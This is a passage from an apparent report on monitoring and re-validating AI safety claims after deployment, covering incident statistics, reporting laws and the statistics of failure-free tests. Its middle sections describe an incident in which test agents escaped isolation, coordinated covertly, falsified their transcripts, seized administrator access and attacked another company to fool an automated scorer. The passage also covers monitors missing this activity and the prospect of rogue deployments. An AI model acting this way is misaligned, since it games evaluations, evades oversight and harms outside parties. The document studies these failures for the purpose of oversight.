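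| B | The price of computing falls to a third of its level at release | Repeat the exercise with what $1,000 now buys |
| B | New agent software raises the score on the secret tests | Repeat the exercise with that software |
| B | A new version of the model | Repeat the exercise |

The parties should base the trigger levels on what they already know. In the earlier example, Model X lied more often about research than in everyday conversations, and its overall rate would reach claim A's limit of 5 when research made up 30% of conversations. A trigger at 20%, when the rate would be 4, leaves some time to act. For claim B, cutting the price of computing to a third would add about one step to the model's average. The validator should act before the price falls tenfold, when the model could probably finish some attempts.

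### What each result requires

If a faulty grader caused claim A's alarm, the developer only needs to add a dated correction to the report. If the conversations are genuine but too few to determine the rate, the developer should widen the interval. It should also widen the interval if the rate is within the limit but above its forecast, because its forecasts have proved less accurate than it thought.

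A confirmed rate above 5 per 100,000 means the release decision was based on a false claim. The developer could add a safeguard, such as software that checks the model's statements against the tool log before the user sees them, but it would then have to register a new claim about what reaches users. It could also restrict access by turning off tools in the settings where the model lies most. Withdrawing a model for one lie in 10,000 conversations would usually be excessive, but it might be right if no safeguard worked and the lies concerned something like medical test results.

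For claim B, the response to a reproduced success depends on whether the safeguards were on. If Model X completes the attack only with its safeguards off, the developer has to correct the capability claim and then test the safeguards much more thoroughly, since its case for release now depends on them. If the public version completes the attack, the developer should immediately restrict the relevant abilities to vetted users and investigate afterwards, because a few days of unnecessary restriction does less harm than a few days of helping attackers. If restriction fails and the danger to real networks is serious, the developer should withdraw the model. A developer that has already published the weights can't do this, because it can't delete other people's copies. Anyone releasing weights therefore needs much stronger evidence beforehand.

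### Who may decide

The validator should decide whether a trigger has occurred and whether the claim still stands, because the developer has an interest in saying that nothing has changed. The developer controls the servers and has to carry out any restriction, so it should name someone who can order one immediately. The developer's leadership or a regulator should decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

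At Anthropic, all of these decisions are internal. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on a Risk Report and any resulting deployment plans. The officer, a member of staff, also interprets the policy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, receive the decisions afterwards. They must approve the report only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk from other companies' models. The Trust can also request an outside review.

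The threshold for automated research shows why it matters who interprets a trigger. On 15 July, Anthropic said its models had not crossed it, but METR thought it plausible that they had by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, that it had met the threshold. The company based this "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

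Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a model and the other is about the company's direction. The distinction can affect outside review. The policy guarantees a full external review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. If the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has, readers can't easily tell whether the guarantee applies. Anthropic has sought reviews anyway, but a trigger should specify whether it measures a model's progress or the company's.

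Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. His proposed law would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could then block internal training and use as well as commercial releases. That would close an important gap, since a validator of public models may never learn about a dangerous internal one. It would also require regulators to understand unreleased systems well enough to avoid blocking safe ones.

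### Current duties to monitor and update

NIST AI 800-4 describes problems but creates no duties. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes furthest. Signatories agree to monitor their models after release and to run lighter tests at trigger points they define in advance, for example by time or computing power. They must update the risk report they give the EU's AI Office if they have reason to believe their justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. The Code's examples of such reasons include new tools, more computing power for each answer, changes in how people use the model, and serious incidents. If the developer is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

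Signatories must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or they will release a more capable one within a month. The exemption for unchanged models is reasonable for some capability tests but less so for claims like A, which new users can make false. The general duty to update still applies when that happens, but signatories can act on it only if someone is monitoring closely enough to notice.

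Anthropic's policy commits it to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Between reports, it will publish an analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It will also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both triggers concern new models, so neither would clearly require an analysis before the next scheduled report if better tools or cheaper computing made an existing model more dangerous.

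Just before a new report appears, the evidence in the old one could be about seven months old. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would have grown by a factor of 2.8 in that time. Outside reviews take longer still. The dates in METR's *Updates* show that its two reviews of the August report, which covered models as of 15 July, appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. The second, in November, came out four days before the date on the system card for Mythos 5.2. Such reviews can expose faults in a developer's reasoning, but they are too slow to give early warning of new risks.

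### The cost of testing more often

Anthropic originally planned to evaluate its models every three months, but in 2024 it finished one round three days late and extended the interval to six months. It said that the delay had allowed better elicitation and that a longer interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. According to the changelog in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the three-month schedule had also forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of other work. The changelog also lists a trigger that accompanied the six-month interval, a fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.

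A good argument against repeating full evaluations too often is that a rushed test with poor elicitation may wrongly suggest that a model is safe, which could be worse than relying on an older, careful test. But a company also saves money and trouble by testing less, so its own account of the trade-off isn't enough to decide how often to test.

The argument is much weaker against cheap checks. If a conversation averages 3,000 tokens and grading costs $2 per million tokens, checking 20,000 conversations a week would cost $120. Fifty attempts at the exercise in claim B, at $1,000 each, would cost $50,000, and a laboratory trial for claim C would take months. These prices are invented, but they illustrate why a validator should run the first three steps constantly and the fourth only on a schedule or when a trigger occurs.

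Developers can reduce the cost of checking traffic by using a cheap model to scan everything and a better one to examine whatever looks suspicious, as Anthropic proposed in 2024. But the better model never examines cases that the cheap one misses, so if each catches 90% of the cases it reads, together they catch only 81%.

Besides money, the consultancy iason lists privacy concerns and a shortage of expertise as obstacles in its summary of the NIST report. Expertise may be the harder constraint for outside validators, because someone has to investigate each alarm, and few people have both the skills and the permission to read the conversations.

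### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, relationships and work, and many would object to a stranger reading what they wrote. In the weekly check of claim A, reviewers would read only the conversations the grader flags, so a more accurate grader protects privacy as well as saving time. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 innocent conversations, a sample of 20,000 will produce about two false alarms and one real case, so reviewers would read about three conversations a week. If it wrongly flags 1 in 1,000, they would read about 21.

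Automated reading of conversations is still surveillance, even if nobody sees most of the results. A developer that already scans conversations for misuse would add little surveillance by running another grader on the same computers, but letting an outside party read the flagged conversations is a larger change. The developer can remove names first, but the details of a conversation may still identify someone. Outside reviewers should therefore work on the developer's premises, under the same confidentiality rules as its staff, and keep only the label they gave each conversation.

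Adding random noise to the weekly counts would do more harm than good. Organisations commonly use this technique to stop anyone from working out whether a particular person's data are included in a statistic. A typical amount of noise for a count has a standard deviation of 1.4, while the weekly count for claim A has a standard deviation of only 1 at the limit, so the noise would hide real changes in the count. The validator should see the exact count in confidence, and the developer can publish totals with added noise over longer periods, when the noise matters less.

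Some users and businesses will refuse any outside checking, and a developer may have promised them that nobody will look at their conversations. The validator should respect this and state what share of traffic it couldn't sample. It can partly compensate with conversations from volunteers or simulated ones, though these may not resemble the missing traffic. If most of a model's use is off limits, the validator can say whether claim A holds for the conversations it sampled, but should mark the claim as untested for the rest.

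## Gathering incident reports and investigating failures

Sampled monitoring can measure common misbehaviour, but it will usually miss a rare event. If Model X handles 2.5 million conversations a week and a validator grades 20,000, each conversation has a 0.8% chance of being sampled. Incident reports start from something that has already gone wrong, so they can reveal failures that nobody was sampling for. They can also come from people outside the company. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed an attack on its systems, and on 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible. Sampling production traffic would not have helped, because the agents were in an internal test.

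### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally in February and March 2026. It documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, for instance by faking results or leaving their test environments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Calculating how often such incidents occur would also require knowing how many tasks the agents attempted.

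The count also excludes incidents that nobody noticed. When OpenAI re-examined old training runs after the July attack, it found kinds of cheating it had not identified before.

Companies also choose what to disclose. METR let each participant withdraw without public notice. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers can't use the 44 incidents to rank them. Disclosures also tend to come in clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta both said, in the weeks after the attack, that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. Monthly disclosures would therefore surge that summer even if the models had behaved no worse than in spring. According to *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, the public knows about OpenAI's internal failures only because the agents happened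 to hit another company. That is probably right about most of the details, since OpenAI had not disclosed earlier warning signs.

The number of incidents depends on how an incident is defined. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. One database could record the attack as one incident and another as 700, and a developer that switched between these rules would appear to have become much safer or much more dangerous.

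Drug regulators have studied under-reporting for decades. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that estimated the share of side effects that go unreported. The median estimate was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. At the median, 60 reports would represent 1,000 actual cases. The same 60 reports would represent about 330 cases at 82% and 3,000 at 98%.

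These multipliers do not carry over to AI, where a developer's logs may record events that a doctor would never hear about. But even in medicine, which has had reporting systems for much longer, the same number of reports could reflect totals that differ ninefold. A validator should therefore treat incident reports as good evidence that a kind of failure exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

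### Estimating how many incidents both lists missed

If two organisations collect incidents separately, the overlap between their lists gives a rough idea of how many both have missed. Suppose a developer's list has 40 incidents, a public database has 30, and 12 appear on both:

estimated total = 40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The public database contains 12 of the developer's 40 incidents, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, its 30 entries imply a total of 100. Together, the two lists contain 58 different incidents, so about 42 are on neither. Because these numbers are small, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 65 to 130, accounting only for chance.

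The calculation assumes that an incident on one list is no more likely than any other to appear on the second, but in practice it usually is. A journalist may learn of an incident from the developer's announcement, and a dramatic incident is likely to reach both lists while a dull one reaches neither. The invented figures below show how much this can change the result.

| | Conspicuous incidents | Quiet incidents | All |
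|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| On the developer's list | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| On the public database | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Expected on both | 12 | 0.7 | 12.7 |

The lists are as long as before and overlap by almost the same amount, so the formula gives about 95, although the true total is 200. Overlapping sources therefore make the estimate too low, and a validator should present it as a probable minimum.

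The estimate can also be too high. If the developer's list is anonymised and the validator fails to recognise three of the 12 shared incidents, the overlap falls to nine and the estimate rises to 133. The validator should ask for dates and model versions before using the formula so that it can match entries properly.

### What the law requires developers to report

Legal duties to report incidents could make incident lists more complete, but they cover only certain events. New York's RAISE Act, the newest of the three laws below, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

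| Law | What developers must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" under the Act. The Code allows 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |
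| California's SB 53 | Death or injury caused by tampering with or theft of a model's weights, or by loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Categories similar to California's | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

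The Code requires the most useful information from its signatories, who must describe the chain of events, analyse the root cause and include relevant data on near misses. This covers much of what a validator would want, but none of these laws gives validators the right to see the reports. The EU can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and they might learn of incidents that way. California exempts the reports from public-records requests and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. A validator should therefore secure a contractual right to receive a copy of every report on the day the developer files it.

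It's unclear how far these duties would have applied to the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, which rules out several of California's categories. The deception category doesn't require an injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to elicit it, and it requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue on either ground that the category didn't apply. The Code's five-day limit fits a cyberattack better, but OpenAI never put the model mainly responsible on the market. A developer that wants a useful incident list will have to record much more than the law requires.

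### Investigating the evaluation as well as the incident

A company investigating an incident usually wants to know how to stop it from happening again. A validator also needs to know what the incident implies about the evaluation, and can work that out in four steps.

1. **Find the claim that failed.** One lie about tools would not refute claim A, which allows 1,000 of them in 20 million conversations. One completed attack would refute claim B. If no entry in the register covers the incident, the developer has overlooked a risk and needs to add a claim.
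2. **Ask whether the test could have caught it.** The validator reruns the original test on the version involved. If the failure now appears, the first test may have been too small or the developer may have ignored a warning. If it does not appear, the test probably lacks some condition that mattered.
3. **Decide whether the cause is local or general.** The validator changes one condition at a time, such as the task, the safeguards or the model. A fault in one task is local, whereas a habit that the model learned in training could appear anywhere.
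4. **List the other claims that share the cause.** If a grader missed the behaviour, every claim that relies on that grader needs review.

The third step needs many runs. If a behaviour does not recur in 100 attempts, its true rate could still be as high as 3%.

On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for how outside researchers could investigate such incidents, which fits the second and third steps well. As The Decoder describes it, investigators would first establish which models were involved, under what conditions and with which safeguards. They would also ask how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

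To answer these questions, investigators would need to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

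### The attack on Hugging Face

The incident began during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and tried to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. From 8 July, agents reached the internet and left one another messages on an internal system. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

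Signs had been appearing for two months. OpenAI traces the first messages between agents to May, when an internal team observed some of this activity and some unauthorised internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff linked it to an ExploitGym run and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. They rebuilt the service, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July.

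OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and writes that the leaders in charge of incident response had not recognised the significance of the messages. Staff had closed the security hole without finding out why the agents were looking for holes. A trigger agreed in advance could have prevented this if it had suspended testing until someone explained the agents' behaviour, not just until the service was secure.

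OpenAI also claims that the monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is encouraging, but by then OpenAI knew what to look for. A validator should test the monitor on incidents that its designers have not seen.

### What the outside investigators could see

The day after METR published its proposal, it and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI on a much narrower investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) answers seven questions about the attack, six of which closely resemble questions in the proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

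| METR's proposal | The investigation |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | Could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Read complete records | About 1,300 agents' transcripts, including their raw reasoning, covering an estimated 90% or more of activity on the message board |
| Interview staff | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search training for the cause | Out of scope |
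| Judge the developer's planned fixes | Out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

OpenAI said that its own researchers could not run the main model either. It had shut the model down and locked away the weights, which was a sensible way to contain it. But investigators cannot reproduce a behaviour without the model, so a developer should keep a copy that they can run in isolation.

The investigation improved a lot as OpenAI provided more data. The initial plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps. At first, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, a method that over-represents the worst conduct. They later received nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected simply by whether the agent had used the message board. Until then, they had mistaken the name of a leading agent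 for a stage of the agents' project.

They also checked how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random from the board and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this, they estimated that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any validator that depends on a developer for its data could use the same check.

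The records were not entirely trustworthy, because agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. The falsifications the team found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but it might have missed subtler ones. In October, METR argued that companies should treat the tools they use to observe agents as security-critical.

### What they found

Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack began quickly took part.

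The findings corrected some earlier accounts. The agents' reasoning shows that they knew the attack was out of scope and unethical, whereas Fortune (2026) had suggested in July that the models might not have considered their actions cheating. The agents joined because they expected the attack to help the group and were generally inclined to help other agents.

The two August reports also differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI describes agents trying to find or steal solutions, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. A developer could address the first motive by hiding the answers better, but the second could cause the same problem in other tests with automated scorers. The outside account seems more convincing on this point, because the agents had found a way to produce answers early on and kept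 going. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

### How independent the investigation was

Critics argued that the investigation could not be called independent, because OpenAI controlled its terms. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, which excluded the first messages in May and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, and its feedback led to changes in emphasis and tone. For intellectual-property reasons, it capped direct quotations from the agents' reasoning at 30 in the public report. The team took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits.

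Wijk and colleagues disclose most of this themselves. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

The team's dependence on AI agents for much of the analysis may be a more serious problem for accuracy. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and the team could not rule out that it had lied. They noticed no specific case of lying, but a second analysis by another company's model would have been a useful check.

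These limits affect the individual anecdotes more than the counts of agents and messages, which are based on large datasets that the team tested for gaps. The team could not always check the AI's summaries of the anecdotes against the transcripts. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour, so there is no independent finding on that question. The team did not see OpenAI's report before publication or verify its claims, so their involvement is not an endorsement of OpenAI's explanation.

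### Which claims failed

The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, but the attack refuted the testing's assumption that the agents were isolated. It also weakened the claim that a high ExploitGym score shows skill at exploiting the intended flaw, because nothing checked how agents got their answers and cheating would have counted as success. A validator should ask OpenAI to regrade earlier results from the same set-up.

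ExploitGym could not have identified the behaviour as a risk because it measures what models can do, not what they tend to do. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack systems outside their task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, running the model with the software and instructions used in OpenAI's products could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The improvement is large but relative. If 10% of agents misbehaved under research conditions, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 0.1%, or 30 agents in a run of 30,000. The result is also weak evidence about research runs, which often lack those protections.

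OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents. The evidence for the first cause, which is local, is strong. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Removing the impossible tasks would probably prevent many similar incidents.

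But OpenAI's evidence also points to a more general cause. In training, models had sometimes received rewards after cheating or probing systems they were not supposed to touch, and both behaviours became more common in runs that contributed to the main model. In one such run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level while the more serious kind rose sharply, so anyone tracking only the total would have missed the change. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures suggest that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, although their incidents may have had other causes.

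### What earlier evaluations had said

Outside evaluators had already described much of this behaviour. In June, METR (2026) reported that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to complete them. It knew of no cases, outside artificial scenarios, of agents taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. Both findings fit the July incident fairly well, since the agents seized control of other systems in order to pass a test.

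The Frontier Risk Report had also judged that agents inside the four companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR thought the agents could not yet make these deployments hard to shut down, but expected that to change substantially within months. The July agents don't fit the definition exactly, because they were running in a test that OpenAI had authorised, but METR had identified the right kind of danger. It had not given a rate, or predicted that hundreds of agents would join a single attack, so nobody can score its warning for calibration.

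METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol should be revisited after the July attack. METR had found it somewhat reassuring that Sol cheated openly enough for OpenAI to notice. The agents in the July attack were just as open in their reasoning, but OpenAI had focused its monitoring of that reasoning on internal coding work and did not notice the attack until it was over. A safety claim that relies on misbehaviour being visible should therefore specify who monitors for it and in which settings.

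Claims about Astra also need review. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model regained administrator access to the service that OpenAI had rebuilt. OpenAI says this model belonged to the same family as Astra but had different later training, which it says shapes much of a model's behaviour. That may be a good reason to expect Astra to behave differently, but the outside investigation did not cover this episode, so a validator would have to test Astra directly.

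## Severe and rare outcomes: what an absence of events can show

An investigation starts from a failure that someone noticed. For the most severe outcomes, such as a biological attack, there may be no failures to investigate, and a developer may cite that clean record as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how many chances the event had to occur and how likely someone was to notice it if it did.

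### The rule of three

Suppose an event has probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent, so the result of one tells you nothing about the next. The chance of seeing no events in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

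When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on its rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this kind of calculation to surgeons who claim that nobody dies in their operations. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10%.

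If a validator finds no events in 1 million conversations with an AI model, the upper bound on the event rate is 3 per million. The model could then produce 3,000 events in 1 billion conversations without contradicting the test. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, the validator would need about 300 million conversations with no events.

The true rate could be far below the bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate. An estimate also needs a prior, a view of which rates were plausible before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. After 1 million clean trials, for example, one common prior gives an expected rate of 1 per million and another gives half that. Anyone who needs an estimate should therefore explain their prior.

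Events may have occurred even if nobody detected any. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of drug trials to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. If a grader catches 80% of cases, the bound rises from 3/n to 3.75/n.

### How far a clean test should shift the odds

The rule of three identifies the rates that a clean record makes implausible. A decision-maker may also want to know how much the record should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from July, calculates this by comparing a riskier model, which gives a harmful response to a share p of prompts, with a safer one that does so half as often. The likelihood ratio is the chance of a clean test with the riskier model divided by the chance with the safer one:

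likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by this ratio. If p is 1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.995, or about 0.995. After 138 clean prompts the odds have fallen by about half, so an evaluator who began with even odds should now see a one in three chance that the model is the riskier one.

If p is 0.1%, each clean prompt multiplies the odds that the model is the riskier one by 0.9995. After 520 prompts, the size of a widely used test called AdvBench, the odds have been multiplied by 0.77, and the probability has fallen from 50% to 44%. The change is small because even the riskier model would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

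The table gives the number of clean prompts needed for larger shifts, from Kaur.

| Shift in the odds | Riskier model's rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| Tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The required shift depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, a decision-maker who starts from even odds that the model is safe needs evidence that raises those odds a hundredfold before releasing it.

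The derivation is correct, and Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary. But the figures depend on which two models the evaluator compares. If the safer model never gave a harmful response, the twofold shift at 1% would take 69 clean prompts instead of 138. A shift towards the safer model also doesn't show that this model is safe enough, since a 0.5% rate of harmful responses could still be unacceptable.

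Kaur also argues that when harm is fairly common, a clean test is stronger evidence than a single observed failure. At a rate of 1%, the riskier model would on average fail about five of 520 prompts and the safer one between two and three. Seeing only one failure therefore favours the safer model by about 7 to 1, and seeing none favours it by about 14 to 1. This reasoning does not apply to a claim that a model cannot do something, because one reproducible failure refutes that claim.

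According to the preprint, no benchmark of feasible size can provide the required evidence when harm is rare enough. A benchmark limited to 100,000 prompts cannot provide it for even a twofold shift if the riskier model's harm rate is below about 1.4 per 100,000. But that limit is an assumption. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations, which would lower the minimum rate to about 1 in a million, though they still rely on traditional tests for the rarest risks.

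### When prompts are not independent

These calculations count every prompt as a separate trial. In practice, testers often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. A standard correction gives the number of independent prompts that would be about as informative:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of prompts in each family of similar prompts, and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. If the 520 prompts come in families of 25 and ρ is only 0.1, they provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

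Evaluators also need to specify what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers therefore cannot calculate the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience than the share of prompts that produced a harmful response.

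Even a large set of independent prompts can bound the event rate only for prompts of the same kind. To apply the result to real use, an evaluator has to assume that the test prompts resemble real ones. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show that the test prompts differ from what attackers would ask.

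### Why a more discriminating test beats a larger one

A test is informative if safe and unsafe models get different results, and adding prompts is an expensive way to achieve this. Suppose a team of experts spends two weeks trying to extract dangerous instructions from a model. They would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If they fail, the likelihood ratio is

(1 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

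One failed campaign therefore shifts the odds ninefold towards the acceptable model. Using these invented rates, Kaur calculates that a fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence when the riskier model's rate is 0.1%.

A high success rate against unsafe models does not by itself make failed campaigns strong evidence that a model is acceptable. If the experts also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would shift the odds by less than eightfold. If they succeeded equally often against both kinds, their failure would provide no evidence.

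The campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the experts use, because each attempt builds on the last. Counting 100 prompts as 100 trials would greatly overstate the evidence. To estimate the success rate against unsafe models, the evaluator needs a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers often build such models but rarely report how often their testers succeed against them. A validator should ask for this figure before accepting an unsuccessful attack as evidence of safety. The figure will still be too high if the released model recognises tests and hides its abilities while the control doesn't.

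### What engineers learned from aircraft software

Engineers faced the same problem when they began to rely on software to fly aircraft. One common requirement was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this was not excessive. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

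Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, a single copy would run for 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but engineers could rarely afford more than ten.

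Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. The most common faults tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. For one program, Butler and Finelli projected that 23 faults would have to be removed before it was reliable enough, and that finding the last would take about 340,000 years. AI developers who repair weaknesses in their safeguards probably face a similar pattern, because the prompts that still get past the safeguards after many repairs will be the rare ones.

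Littlewood and Strigini also calculated what a failure-free record says about the future. Suppose software has run for time t₀ without failing, and the observer starts with no reason to favour any failure rate over another. The chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a system that has run for some time without failure has only even odds of running that long again without one. After six months without an incident, the chance of another six months without one is 50%, and the chance reaches 95% only for periods of about ten days or less.

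The formula follows from averaging over all the failure rates that could have produced the record. Very low rates would make a long period without failure likely, but rates of around one failure per six months are also consistent with six months without one. An observer with good reasons to expect a low rate can be more confident, but most of that confidence comes from those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who could test software for only 1,000 hours could conclude that it would typically last a million hours only by essentially believing so before the test.

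A developer's history of safe releases adds less than one might expect. If n earlier products all met the requirement and the observer starts from ignorance, the chance that the next one will is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After nine successes and no failures, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that the next product succeeds at 10/11, which leaves a 9% chance of failure. The calculation assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones. This is a weak assumption for frontier models, because developers build each one to do things its predecessors couldn't. They also replace models every few months, so no single model builds up a long record.

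The required record grows quickly if even one event would be unacceptable. To be 95% confident that the chance of any event in the next N conversations is below 1%, the rate has to be below 0.01/N. By the rule of three, this takes

n = 3 / (0.01 / N) = 300 × N

clean conversations. If the invented Model X handles 2.5 million conversations a week, a validator would need about 300 years of clean use to support that claim for one more year. Most of that evidence could come only from using the model, which is the activity whose safety is in question.

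AI developers can collect data much faster than aircraft engineers. A large service can handle billions of queries a day, so it could accumulate 300 million conversations in hours. At the invented price used earlier, $6 per 1,000 conversations, grading them would cost $1.8 million, which a large company could afford. But if the grader wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000, people would have to read 30,000 false alarms.

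Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found that cheaper computing had made very long tests more practical for ordinary software too. They argued that the main doubt is then whether the test equipment can be trusted, including whatever decides if an output is correct, which for AI is the grader. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the grader cannot recognise the dangerous behaviour at all. Even an unsafe model would then have at least a 5% chance of a clean result, so no number of clean conversations could raise the odds that the model is safe more than twentyfold. After a few thousand clean conversations, a validator might learn more by testing the grader on known examples than by grading another million conversations.

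### Oversampling risky conversations

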